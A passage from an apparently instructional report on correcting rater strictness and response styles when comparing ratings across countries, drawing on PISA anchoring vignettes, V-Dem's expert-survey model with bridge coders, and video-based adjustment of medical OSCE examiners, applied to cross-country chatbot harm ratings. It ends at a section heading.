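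The simpler recoding method also had large effects. In *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*, He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017) applied it to data from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. In the raw data, the five places with the highest teacher support scores were Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia. After recoding with the best and worst vignettes, the top five were Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan. He, Buchholz and Klieme take this as a sign that the vignettes removed a habit of modest answering in Asia. The slope between teacher support and mathematics scores rose from −0.02 to 0.10.

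### Correlations that the adjustment creates

Better agreement with test scores does not by itself show that the adjustment works. In *The effects of vignette scoring on reliability and validity of self-reports*, von Davier, Shin and colleagues (2018) showed that the recoding can raise correlations even between answers drawn independently at random. The recoding also raises Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely the answers on a scale go together.

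Subtraction gives a simplified picture of how this happens. Let y₁ and y₂ be a student's answers to two questions, and let v be the student's rating of a vignette. Suppose the three are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Subtracting v from both answers gives

Cov(y₁ − v, y₂ − v) = Var(v) = 1

Each adjusted answer has a variance of 2, so their correlation is 1/2, which comes entirely from the shared v. The recoding compares answers with vignette ratings instead of subtracting those ratings, but a student who rates the vignettes high still gets a lower position on every question.

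The same thing can happen with a test score M:

Cov(y − v, M) = Cov(y, M) − Cov(v, M)

If y is unrelated to M but high scorers rate the vignettes more harshly, the adjusted answer will correlate positively with M. In PISA, countries whose students rated the worst teacher more harshly had higher mathematics scores. The correlations He and colleagues report are 0.65 for the support vignettes and 0.72 for classroom management. For the best teacher in each set, the correlations were below 0.1. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* finds that just one of the three vignettes may account for the reversal between countries, and the correlations above suggest it is the one describing the worst teacher.

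This result has two possible explanations. Students in high-scoring countries may hold teachers to higher standards, as He and colleagues expected, in which case the vignettes correct for a real difference in thresholds. Alternatively, rating vignettes may be partly a reading test. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* discusses the PISA vignettes as a task that draws on cognitive ability. Students who put the classroom vignettes in the wrong order averaged 443 points in mathematics, compared with 481 for the rest. The share who misordered the support vignettes ranged from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania. If weaker students misread the description of the worst teacher in the vignettes and rate him too generously, the adjustment lowers their own teachers' scores. The adjusted rating then works partly like a test score, so it would correlate with mathematics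 scores.

He and colleagues also support the adjustment with tests of scalar invariance. A scale has scalar invariance when students with the same underlying level give the same average answer to each question, whatever country they live in. The recoded answers generally came closer to this than the raw ones. But He and colleagues also recoded the support answers with the classroom vignettes and the classroom answers with the support vignettes, and both scales passed. Across students, the scores from the matching and mismatched vignettes correlated at only 0.44 to 0.48, so they can't both be good measures of the same thing, even though both passed the test.

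A test of scalar invariance checks whether the differences between countries are consistent across the questions on a scale. If students in one country answer every question half a point higher out of habit, the scale passes the test, and the half point looks like the effect of better teachers in the model.

A developer who corrects harm ratings with anchors could run into the same problem. If the corrected ratings agree better with an automatic harm classifier than the raw ones did, the developer could replace the raters' real scores with random numbers, keep their anchor ratings and apply the correction again. Any agreement with the classifier that remains must come from the anchors.

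### Measuring response styles

Another approach is to measure a particular response style and remove its effect. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* (Weiss and Roberts, 2018) lists the main response styles, along with disacquiescence, a general tendency to disagree.

| Style | Habit | A simple index |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescent | Agreeing whatever the statement | Share of answers that agree, minus share that disagree |
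| Extreme | Choosing the ends of the scale | Share of answers in either end category |
| Midpoint | Staying in the middle | Share of answers in the middle category |

The index has to come from questions on unrelated subjects. If a student strongly agrees with four statements praising a teacher, the teacher may be excellent. Picking the ends of the scale on 15 questions about different things is better evidence of a response style, because the student is unlikely to feel strongly about all of them. Including contradictory statements helps measure acquiescence, because a student who agrees both that lessons are orderly and that they are chaotic is probably agreeing out of habit.

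He and Van de Vijver (2016), in *Correcting for Scale Usage Differences among Latin American Countries, Portugal, and Spain*, built an extreme-style index this way for 39,045 students in nine countries. They took 15 questions at random from those about learning and teaching, left out the ones on teacher support, and counted how often each student chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The answers to different questions had an average correlation of only 0.15, so they didn't all reflect one attitude. The index was fairly noisy, with an average reliability of 0.61 on a scale where 1 means no random error. (With four categories there is no midpoint, so a student who avoids the ends must be using the middle two.)

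He and Van de Vijver also measured overclaiming, the habit of claiming knowledge one can't have. The questionnaire asked students how well they knew various mathematical concepts, three of which did not exist.

An analysis in *Cahiers des sciences de l'education n 39* (2022) examined a response style common to many PISA questions. Country differences in this style correlated strongly with an acquiescence index but only weakly with an extreme-style index. Correcting only for extreme answers could therefore miss much of the difference in response style between countries.

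A block of unrelated questions is useful for harm ratings because every rater can answer it, even if each country's raters judge only their own country's outputs. In that nested design, counting how often raters give a 4 for harm is a poor measure of response style, because raters in a country with worse outputs will give more 4s and appear to have an extreme style.

### Removing a style from the scores

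The simplest correction uses regression. The analyst estimates how much scores rise with the style index, then subtracts the part that the index predicts:

corrected score = score − b × (rater's index − average index)

Suppose the average rater chooses an end category for 20% of the unrelated questions, and one rater does so for 60%. If b is 1.5, the correction lowers this rater's scores by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. An average score of 3.4 across several very harmful outputs becomes 2.8.

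But extreme raters' scores shift towards both ends of the scale, while the formula moves them all in one direction. Where other raters would give a mild output a 1, this rater may give it a 0. The correction turns the 0 into −0.6, even further from the other raters' 1. The problem is smaller when nearly all the answers are on one side of the scale, as with the PISA statements about classroom management, where more than 83% of students agreed with three of the four. Harm ratings usually cover the whole range, so b would have to differ between mild and serious outputs.

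The slope b can also reflect real harm. If one country has both more extreme raters and worse outputs, a regression on the pooled data will attribute some of the harm to response style. Estimating b within each country, from differences between raters who judge the same or similar outputs, avoids this.

A second correction standardises each rater's scores, which doesn't require a style index. The analyst subtracts the rater's own mean from every score and divides by the rater's own standard deviation. Suppose two raters judge the same four outputs:

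| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, raw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Rater 2, raw | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Either rater, standardised | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

Rater 2 is stricter on average and spreads the scores out twice as far. After standardising, the two raters agree completely.

Item response models take a third approach and estimate the style along with the opinion. One kind splits an answer on a four-point agreement scale into two choices. The person first decides whether to agree or disagree, and then whether to do so strongly:

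P(strongly agree) = P(agree) × P(strong)

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(strong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η − c)))

Here θ is the person's attitude, η is their tendency to choose extreme answers, and b and c are parameters of the question. A five-point scale needs another step for choosing the midpoint. For example, two students might each have a 0.7 chance of agreeing that their teacher is helpful. Whether they agree or disagree, the first has a 0.2 chance of doing so "strongly" and the second has a 0.6 chance. On a scale from 1 to 4, the first student's answers will average 2.78 and the second's 2.94, although the model gives both the same θ.

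The split assumes that the choice between "agree" and "strongly agree" reveals only style. This assumption is doubtful for opinions and even more doubtful for harm, where the step from 3 to 4 is supposed to mean that an output is more harmful. More elaborate models can let the opinion influence both choices, but they need more data to separate opinion from style. *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint* found that such models' style estimates did not closely match separate measures of style. A likely reason is that one short scale contains too little information about a person's habits.

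### Why standardising each rater fails in a nested design

In the example of the two raters, standardising worked because both judged the same outputs. Suppose instead that rater *r* judges *n* outputs from one country. The score for output *i* is

x(r, i) = h(i) + s(r) + e(r, i)

where h is the harm level, s is the rater's strictness and e is noise. The rater's mean score is h̄(r) + s(r) + ē(r), where h̄(r) is the average harm of the outputs this rater saw and ē(r) is the average noise. Subtracting the mean leaves

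x(r, i) − x̄(r) = [h(i) − h̄(r)] + [e(r, i) − ē(r)]

The adjustment removes the strictness s(r), as intended, but it also removes the average harm h̄(r). Every rater's adjusted scores now average zero, so the means for countries A and B are both zero, and so is the gap between them. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this.

In the chatbot example, the 0.8 gap becomes zero whether the chatbot in country B is 0.8 more harmful, equally harmful or 0.3 less harmful. The zero comes from assuming that every rater saw equally harmful outputs on average, but it can be mistaken for evidence that the chatbot is equally safe everywhere. Within one country, the adjusted scores can still show which outputs are worse, provided the raters saw similar mixtures of them.

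WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, had a milder form of this problem in its contest between translation systems. For several years, the organisers had annotators score translations from 0 to 100, standardised each annotator's scores and averaged them by system. This is reasonable if every annotator sees a similar mixture of systems. But the procedure's statistical assumptions held less well once annotators began scoring sentences within whole documents. Rebecca Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, ran simulations with real contest data and found that an unusually good or bad system could change the rankings.

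A hypothetical contest between two translation systems shows why. Two equally strict annotators each judge many translations from the two systems. Each system's translations vary around its average with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| System | Annotator | Average raw score | Average standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 20 | −0.93 |
| Q | 1 | 70 | 0.93 |
| R | 2 | 75 | −0.45 |
| S | 2 | 85 | 0.45 |

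System Q is worse than both R and S, but standardising ranks it first because the only other system its annotator judged was the very poor P. If P had not been included and annotator 1 had judged only Q, Q's standardised average would have been zero, placing it between R and S. The raw scores give the right order here because the annotators are equally strict. With real annotators, nobody would know they were equally strict without some overlap in what they judged.

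Anchor items can provide the overlap in a comparison of countries. The developer can compute each rater's mean on only the shared outputs and subtract it from all of that rater's scores. This removes the strictness without removing the harm gap. Dividing by the rater's standard deviation on the shared outputs would also correct for a stretched scale, although a standard deviation from a handful of anchors is very imprecise. Both steps depend on anchor equivalence.

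### Whether a response style is an error

Even a correction that works as designed might remove something worth keeping. He and Van de Vijver point out that how a person uses a scale may be an integral part of their psychological makeup, and that at the country level it may reflect cultural values. They describe research that links extreme answers to discomfort with ambiguity, and self-enhancement to cultures that value personal honour. On this view, people in some countries normally use strong words to express an opinion, so an analyst who regresses out extreme style may also remove some of the opinion.

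The case for correcting ratings is strongest when the response style can't reflect what is being rated. For example, a student's claim to understand a mathematical concept that doesn't exist gives researchers no information about the teacher. If students who make such claims also rate their teachers higher, self-enhancement is a plausible reason.

If correction removes error, the corrected scores should predict other measures better, or at least more sensibly. He and Van de Vijver compared three corrections of students' ratings of teacher support. The table gives the range, across the nine countries, of the ratings' correlations with two other measures. The first is students' reports of how often the teacher gives clear direction in lessons, which should correlate positively with support, and the second is the mathematics score.

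| Ratings of teacher support | Correlation with teacher direction | Correlation with mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.59 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Corrected for extreme style | 0.52 to 0.64 | −0.10 to 0.03 |
| Corrected for overclaiming | 0.59 to 0.66 | −0.11 to 0.03 |
| Corrected with vignettes | 0.12 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.19 |

The two style corrections hardly changed anything. The vignettes had a large effect, but it is hard to call it an improvement. Two reports by the same student about the same teacher may correlate at 0.6 partly because the student answers both in the same style, and a good correction should reduce that correlation. But the correlation could also fall to 0.2 because the correction added noise. If von Davier and colleagues' criticism is right, we would expect the positive correlations with mathematics even if the vignettes gave researchers no information about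 teachers.

The corrections also produced different results for the countries. In the raw ratings, Spanish students reported less support than students elsewhere. Correcting for either style brought Spain much closer to the others, which He and Van de Vijver find more plausible because they know of no research showing that Spanish teachers are so unsupportive. After correction with the vignettes, Colombia and Peru came out below Spain, Portugal and Mexico. The style corrections achieved scalar invariance, unlike the vignettes, but He and Van de Vijver conclude there is no evidence about which correction gives the most valid scores.

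Personality research has had similar trouble. Weiss and Roberts wrote vignettes for a standard personality questionnaire and tested them on 423 people in Rwanda and 143 in the Philippines. They predicted that the adjusted scores would correlate more strongly with life satisfaction and bad behaviour at work. The correlations with life satisfaction barely changed, and those with bad behaviour fell. Weiss and Roberts count the adjusted scores' higher reliability in the method's favour, but vignette scoring can raise reliability even with random answers.

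A developer could check whether extreme harm ratings come from a general habit of using the ends of a scale. If raters who give many 4s also choose the ends when they judge the brightness of lamps or the length of lines, their 4s partly reflect that habit, and correcting for it should remove little information about harm. If they use the ends only for harm, and similar users are more likely to complain or stop using the chatbot after a bad answer, their 4s are evidence of how the outputs affect people. Correcting the ratings would then make the chatbot look safer for the people its answers upset most.

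## Rating democracy across countries: experts who judge more than one country

Researchers can also compare groups of raters by having some of them judge the other group's items. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, does this on a large scale. More than 5,000 experts have rated political life in 182 countries for the years 1900 to 2025.

In one question, V-Dem asks experts about freedom from political killings, which it defines as killings by the state or its agents, without due process of law, to eliminate political opponents. A score of 0 means the killings are systematic and top leaders typically approve of them. A 2 means they happen occasionally, and a 4 means there are none. Experts can't simply look up the answer, because many governments hide these killings.

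V-Dem aims for five experts per country on each topic, and Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, put the current average at 5.1. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, which helps to avoid a Western bias. Most experts therefore rate only one country. This is the nested design of the chatbot study, with governments in place of chatbot outputs. If experts on country A give it an average of 2.8 and experts on country B give it 3.2, country B may have fewer killings or more lenient experts. (A higher score is better on this scale, so a strict expert, who sees more harm in the same facts, gives lower scores.)

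Comparing experts on the same country is much easier, since they often rate the same hundred years or more. De la Cerda describes the same difficulty in comparing experts across countries in surveys that place political parties on a left–right scale, where experts typically rate only their own country's parties. Earlier research found these placements highly comparable within Europe, but there is little evidence from elsewhere. In a survey about the integrity of elections, *Comparative research is harder than we thought* found that ratings were not comparable between world regions on any of the eleven dimensions.

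### The measurement model

V-Dem combines the ratings with the threshold model introduced earlier. In the March 2026 version, Pemstein and colleagues start from what an expert perceives:

ỹ(c, t, r) = z(c, t) + e(c, t, r)

Here z(c, t) is the true level of freedom from political killings in country c during period t, and ỹ(c, t, r) is the level that expert r perceives. The error e averages zero and has a typical size of σ(r), which is small for a reliable expert. The expert compares the perceived level with their own thresholds, τ(r, 1) to τ(r, 4), and picks one of the five answers. If k numbers the answers from 1 to 5, the probability of answer k is

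P(k) = Φ(γ(r, k) − β(r)·z(c, t)) − Φ(γ(r, k−1) − β(r)·z(c, t))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The reliability β(r) is 1/σ(r), and γ(r, k) is the threshold τ(r, k) divided by σ(r). The outermost thresholds are minus and plus infinity, so the five probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an expert has a reliability of 1 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a country at level 1, the expert's most likely score is 3, with a probability of 0.38. A stricter expert, whose thresholds are all one unit higher, would most likely give that country a 2. The stricter expert's probability of giving each score to a country at level 2 is exactly the same as the first expert's for a country at level 1.

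This is the ambiguity of the nested design again. Raise the true level of country B by d in every period, and raise each of its experts' γ values by β(r)·d. Then

[γ(r, k) + β(r)·d] − β(r)·[z(c, t) + d] = γ(r, k) − β(r)·z(c, t)

Every probability stays the same, so the ratings from country B's own experts contain no information about d.

The reliability term handles disagreement that thresholds cannot explain. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) describes an expert on Russia who rated the Stalinist period as freer from political killings than other periods. Thresholds can change an expert's scores but cannot reverse the order of the periods, so the model gives such an expert a reliability near zero, and their ratings hardly affect the result.

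This treatment is riskier when the dissenting expert may be right. One expert on Canada reported occasional political killings there until the 1960s, while the others reported none since 1900. Marquardt and Pemstein take this as a sign of unreliability, but an expert who knew of cases the others had missed would have given much the same ratings. The model assumes that experts are right on average after adjusting for their thresholds.

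It also needs an assumption about how much thresholds vary:

γ(r, k) ~ Normal(γ_country(k), 0.2)

γ_country(k) ~ Normal(γ_world(k), 0.2)

γ_world(k) ~ Normal(0, 6)

Each expert's thresholds cluster around an average for the experts on that country, and the country averages cluster around a world average. The last number in each line sets the spread. The world average can lie almost anywhere, but the variance of 0.2 in the first two lines keeps experts fairly close together. Two experts on different countries can differ more than two experts on the same country, because the country averages also vary. Pemstein and colleagues chose 0.2 after experimenting and discussing what differences would be reasonable, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

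Clustering helps the model estimate how strict experts are when they have rated only one country. If one expert on country B has also rated country A and turns out to be lenient, the model shifts its estimates for the other experts on country B somewhat toward leniency.

### Bridge coders, lateral coders and vignettes

V-Dem links its experts in three ways.

| Link | What the experts rate | Who has taken part |
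|---|---|---|
| Bridge coding | One or more extra countries over a long period, usually from 1900 or 2005 to the present | 600 to 700 experts, covering 2.5 countries each on average |
| Lateral coding | Several countries at a single date, usually in 2012 | About 350 experts, covering 5.5 countries each on average |
| Vignettes | Invented cases that name no country or year | 599 experts in the first round and 1,400 in the second |

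Both kinds of coder are bridge raters.

Suppose a bridge coder from country A rates freedom from political killings in countries A and B. The coder agrees with the other experts in country A and gives it an average of 2.8, but gives country B an average of 2.6 for years that country B's own experts score at 3.2. If strictness is a simple shift, country B's experts are 0.6 more lenient than country A's. After correcting for this, country B scores 0.2 lower than country A, although its raw average is 0.4 higher.

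A bridge coder is most informative when the two countries have very different histories. A 2018 V-Dem policy brief explains that an expert who rates both a peaceful democracy and a violent dictatorship is likely to use the whole scale, which reveals more of that expert's thresholds. An expert who rates two peaceful countries might give only 4s. V-Dem therefore first encouraged experts to choose contrasting countries. It now directs them to countries with few bridge coders, where adding another one does more to make the resident experts' ratings comparable with everyone else's.

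Bridge coding is limited because few people know several countries well enough to rate them, and many experts justifiably decline to judge any country but their own. In *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys* (2015), Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang used simulations to explore how much overlap the model needed, and developed search methods for choosing the most useful bridges. But Coppedge and colleagues report that even with the current number of bridge coders, the links are too sparse to make the ratings fully comparable.

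V-Dem added anchoring vignettes in its 2015/2016 round to fill the gaps. A vignette contains all the facts needed for a rating, so an expert on Norway and an expert on Cambodia can both rate it without knowing the other's country. The first round had 116 vignettes for 31 questions. The next had 224 for 66 questions, and later rounds covered almost every question that experts answer. Each vignette describes a case close to the border between two answers, where small differences in thresholds are most likely to show.

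The vignettes are optional for most experts, but often nearly 80% of those returning for an update have answered them. Those who take part usually see vignettes for only about a fifth of the questions they have answered. After each round, V-Dem checks whether experts put the vignettes in a consistent order, and in 2018 it replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about 20% of the total. As with the health vignettes, a consistent order is only weak evidence of equivalence.

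The model treats a vignette almost like a country in a given year, except that many more experts have rated it. Vignettes still help calibrate the ratings of an expert who skipped them if other experts who rated the same country answered them.

V-Dem also combines consecutive years in which no expert changes a country's score. If the scores stay the same from 1950 to 1980, the model counts the whole period as a single observation. Otherwise, it would treat thirty identical 4s for a peaceful country as thirty separate pieces of evidence that the experts are consistent. Coppedge and colleagues add that combining years gives more weight to the bridge coders.

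### What happens when links are missing

The model produces an estimate for every country, even one without links. Since the ratings can't determine that country's position, the estimate depends on the prior, the model's starting assumption about the true levels. A common prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It works well when many raters overlap, but it pulls poorly linked countries towards the middle of the scale.

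A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose country B has no links, and its ratings would put it at level 2 if its experts had world-average thresholds. The ratings fit equally well if the country is at 2 − a and its experts' thresholds are all lower by a. Ignoring differences between individual experts, the model prefers the value of a that minimises

(2 − a)²/1 + a²/0.2

The first term penalises levels far from 0, and the second penalises unusual thresholds. The minimum is at a = 1/3, so the estimate for country B falls from 2 to 1.67, although there is no evidence that its experts are lenient. If the country has five separate periods at that level, the first term counts five times and the estimate falls to 1.

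Pemstein and colleagues show the effect with the Netherlands. Political killings there were rare or absent for most of the time after 1900, except during the Nazi occupation. With the common prior, the model pulled the estimates for the other periods towards the middle of the scale, against the experts' ratings. It even lowered the estimate for 2013–2014 compared with the years before, although this was the only period in which every expert gave the country a 4.

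To prevent this, V-Dem replaced the mean of 0 with a different starting point for each country and period:

z(c, t) ~ Normal(ȳ(c, t), 1)

Here ȳ(c, t) is the average raw rating, weighted by how confident each expert felt and rescaled so that the averages for all cases have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With this prior, the Dutch estimates stayed high and 2013–2014 became the best period, though with more uncertainty because some experts had left the project.

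The new starting point amounts to assuming that experts in different countries use the scale in the same way. With enough links between countries, the ratings can correct this assumption if it is wrong, but without any links it cannot be corrected. In the calculation above, if the raw average for country B is also 2, the first term becomes a²/1, so the minimum is at a = 0. The estimate then stays at 2 even if the experts were one unit too lenient and the true level was 1.

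This is sensible for the Netherlands, because historians have good reasons to think political killings were rare there. But the prior treats any country with high raw scores the same way, including one whose experts are lenient. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct for DIF where links are sparse. Only one to three countries are completely unlinked on a typical question, but a country with only one bridge coder depends heavily on that person.

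Comparisons with other measures of democracy provide a partial check. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights ratings and at 0.85 with the Polity2 index. These correlations make it unlikely that V-Dem's overall ranking of countries is wrong. However, they could be just as high if a few poorly linked countries were well out of place, and the other indices also rely on people's judgements. V-Dem is looking into asking experts which of two cases is freer. This question doesn't involve thresholds, and people may be able to answer it even if they wouldn't feel able to score each case.

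### Simulations against plain averages

Nobody knows the true level of political killings in every country, so Marquardt and Pemstein tested the models on simulated ratings. They kept V-Dem's real pattern of which experts had rated which countries and years, including the bridges, and treated the rescaled averages of the real ratings as the true levels. They simulated only the experts' rating habits and the resulting scores. They measured each method's mean squared error, the average squared distance between its estimates and the true levels. Because the true levels had a variance of 1, a method that gave every country the average score would have an error of 1.

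The table compares a plain average with two models that estimate each expert's reliability. One gives every expert their own set of thresholds, as V-Dem does. The other assumes that an expert's thresholds all shift by the same amount.

| How the simulated experts differed | Plain average | Own thresholds | Single shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differences | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Slightly different thresholds, very unequal reliability | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
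| Very different thresholds, very unequal reliability | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Large shifts, equal reliability | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Large shifts, very unequal reliability | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The model with separate thresholds does much better than the plain average when some experts are unreliable and their thresholds vary unevenly. The "very unequal reliability" in these simulations was extreme, since about 18% of experts tended to give higher scores to worse situations. When the experts didn't differ, the model's extra complexity made the estimates slightly worse.

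The surprise is in the fourth row, where experts were equally reliable but differed by large constant shifts. This is the kind of strictness in the chatbot example, and the more flexible model did worse than a plain average. One reason is that it expects experts' thresholds to be close together. When Marquardt and Pemstein fixed everyone's reliability at the same value, the model's error fell from 0.91 to 0.50, which suggests that it had been mistaking strictness for unreliability. It was also overconfident, since its 95% intervals contained the true level only 61% of the time. (Its estimates correlated with the true levels about as well as the plain averages did, so the main damage was to the distances between cases.)

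Marquardt and Pemstein consider shifts this large very unlikely among real experts. In the simulation, the lowest and highest thresholds were only about 1.7 units apart, while the country and individual shifts each had a standard deviation of 1. Many simulated experts would have been more than half the scale away from their colleagues in other countries. Untrained raters judging insults might differ more than political scientists who work from detailed definitions, so a developer should compare both models before trusting either.

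A later paper, *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021), reports better results for the clustered models. These models matched the plain average when experts made small errors and beat it when the errors were large. Models without clustering performed poorly in most conditions tested. With so few links, much of the benefit seems to come from assuming that experts have similar thresholds.

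The 2017 simulations used the common prior with a mean of 0, which differs from current practice. They also report one overall error for all countries and years, which combines mistakes about changes within a country with mistakes about differences between countries. The second kind matters when comparing chatbots across countries. Each simulated expert used the same thresholds in every country, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when bridge coders judge foreign countries by a different standard.

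### Whether bridge coders are typical

The lateral ratings give reason to doubt that experts judge foreign countries as they judge their own. When V-Dem included these ratings in its estimates, some countries' scores jumped in the year the lateral coders rated, because those coders saw the country quite differently from the experts who had rated it for many years. The jumps were mostly within the margin of uncertainty, but they looked like sudden political changes that never happened.

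V-Dem now uses the lateral ratings to estimate thresholds but leaves them out when it estimates a country's score. This removes the jumps but doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed. The lateral coders may have been stricter or more lenient, or they may have known less about the country. An expert who reads only the international press could miss killings that local newspapers reported, and so score the country higher than residents do. The model assumes that errors average zero, so it would tend to attribute the higher score to lenient thresholds. It could then also adjust the expert's ratings of their home country, even though the expert knew the facts there.

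Coppedge and colleagues tested whether personal characteristics such as age, sex, education and views about democracy predicted experts' ratings. Only country of origin consistently did, with domestic experts judging more harshly. Living in a country may make people better informed about its abuses, or less willing to excuse them. Either way, a bridge coder is a domestic expert in one country and a foreigner in the other.

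This can create a false gap between countries. Suppose countries A and B are equally free, and experts everywhere score their own country 0.4 lower than a foreigner would. The resident experts give both countries 2.6, so the raw comparison is correct. A bridge coder from country A gives country A 2.6 and country B 3.0. An analyst who assumes this coder is equally strict with both countries will conclude that country B's experts are 0.4 too strict and raise country B's score to 3.0.

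A bridge coder from country B would produce the opposite error, giving 2.6 to country B and 3.0 to country A. With equal numbers of bridge coders in each direction, the errors cancel. Ten bridge coders who all come from country A would only make the wrong answer look more certain. V-Dem's policy of sending experts to countries with few bridge coders adds links where they are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee equal numbers in both directions.

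The model gives each expert one set of thresholds for all countries, so it can't detect when an expert uses different thresholds for different countries. Pemstein and colleagues recognise that this may happen and are considering ways to allow for it. Doing so would weaken the links between countries, because those links depend on the assumption that each bridge coder applies the same standard to every country they rate.

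Bridge coders are also volunteers, and only about 12% of V-Dem's experts have served as one. People who know two countries well may have travelled more or studied abroad, and may have picked up a more international standard. V-Dem can partly correct for this by comparing bridge coders with their colleagues on the country they both rate. If the bridge coders are more lenient there, the model can allow for it. But the colleagues have never rated the second country, so nobody can check whether they would have changed their standard in the same way when judging it.

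Thresholds can also change with the range of cases a rater has in mind. V-Dem recruited separate experts for the period before 1900 and asked them to rate 1900 to 1920 as well, which other experts had already covered. Many of the historical experts gave the same country higher scores for those years than the other experts did, probably because they were used to the harsher politics of the nineteenth century. Experts who joined later and rated only the years since 2005 could have the reverse problem. V-Dem now asks new recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 too, and their scores have tended to be closer to those of the long-standing experts than earlier recruits' scores were. The recruits may have differed in other ways, but showing raters a common range of cases seems to bring their standards closer together.

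## Medical exams at separate sites: one set of videos for every examiner

V-Dem's experts can rate only countries they know well. Medical examiners are easier to link because they can watch a video of a student from another hospital and mark the performance straight away.

Medical schools test practical skills with an objective structured clinical exam (OSCE). Students move around a circuit of stations and carry out a task at each, such as taking a medical history from an actor, while an examiner marks them. Large schools run several copies of the circuit at once, sometimes at different hospitals. Each group of examiners then sees only its own students. This is a nested design, so a low average on one circuit could mean weaker students or stricter examiners. (As with V-Dem's experts, a strict examiner gives lower scores.)

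In *Developing a video-based method to compare and adjust examiner effects*, Yeates, Cope and colleagues (2019) piloted Video-based Examiner Score Comparison and Adjustment (VESCA), a way to separate the two explanations. They film a few volunteers during the exam. Examiners from every circuit then mark the films for their own station, in addition to their live students. A statistical model uses the film marks to compare the groups of examiners and can adjust every student's marks, including those of students who weren't filmed. The films are anchor items that show real performances, unlike vignettes, which describe invented cases.

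### The many-facet Rasch model

The model that usually joins the live marks to the film marks is the many-facet Rasch model. A facet is anything that affects the mark, such as the student, the station or the examiners. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, write it as

log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = B(n) − D(i) − C(j) − F(k)

P(k) is the probability that student n gets mark k at station i from examiner group j. B(n) is the student's ability, D(i) is the station's difficulty and C(j) is the group's strictness. F(k) is the difficulty of getting mark k instead of the mark below it.

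When the right-hand side is 0, marks k and k−1 are equally likely. If a group one unit stricter examines the same student, the right-hand side falls to −1, and mark k becomes 0.37 times as likely as mark k−1.

All the examiners share the same steps F(k), whereas V-Dem's model gives each expert separate thresholds. Shared steps take less data to estimate, but they can't represent a group that is harsh on weak students and generous to good ones.

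As in V-Dem's model, ratings without overlap can't separate the two causes, because raising B and C by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. But when two groups mark the same film, ability, difficulty and the steps are the same for both, so their log odds differ by C(1) − C(2).

### An adjustment by hand

The arithmetic is easier in marks. For total marks, Yeates and colleagues sometimes use a linear model instead:

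mark = average + student + station + examiner group + noise

In *Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners' graduation-level OSCE judgements*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2024) used this model to compare four medical schools, one in each UK nation. Each school ran two circuits of the same six-station exam, with 87 volunteers in total. The researchers filmed students at the lead school and chose 18 films, three per station. Examiners at all four schools marked the films for their own station on a scale from 6 to 27. The average mark for the same performances was 16.52 at School 2 and 19.96 at School 4.

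The average across the four schools was 18.18. School 2's examiners were therefore 1.66 marks stricter than average, and School 4's were 1.78 marks more lenient. Suppose a student at School 2 has an average mark of 16.00 and a student at School 4 has 18.00. Removing the difference in strictness gives

School 2: 16.00 + 1.66 = 17.66

School 4: 18.00 − 1.78 = 16.22

The pass mark was 16.62, so the student at School 2 now passes and the student at School 4 now fails.

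The actual analysis estimated the strictness of each circuit's examiners separately and also used the live marks. Its adjustments were similar to those from the simple calculation.

| School | Average mark for the films | Median adjustment | Failed on raw marks | Failed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.55 | −0.53 | 1 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| 2 | 16.52 | +1.49 | 9 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| 3 | 17.67 | +0.67 | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
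| 4 | 19.96 | −1.15 | 0 of 23 | 5 of 23 |

The total number of failures rose only from 13 to 14, but 17 students changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. School 2 went from the highest failure rate to the lowest.

The results for individual students are much less certain than the difference between the strictest and most lenient schools. The 95% confidence interval for an adjusted mark extended 1.16 marks either way, slightly more than the typical adjustment of 1.10. With other videos, some of the 17 students might not have crossed the pass mark. The exam also didn't count towards anyone's degree, which may have affected how carefully examiners marked.

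Whether School 2's strictness is an error depends on the purpose of the exam. Yeates and colleagues suggest that examiners may base their expectations on the new doctors they work with, who differ between regions. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment of examiners' scoring* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) explains that some researchers see such differences as legitimate disagreement between experts. These differences usually count as error in exams of this kind, because the exams exist to compare candidates on the same tasks. The UK's medical regulator also requires all new doctors to meet a common threshold. A developer who compares harm across countries has no such requirement to use in deciding whether raters' strictness is an error.

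### Differences within one school

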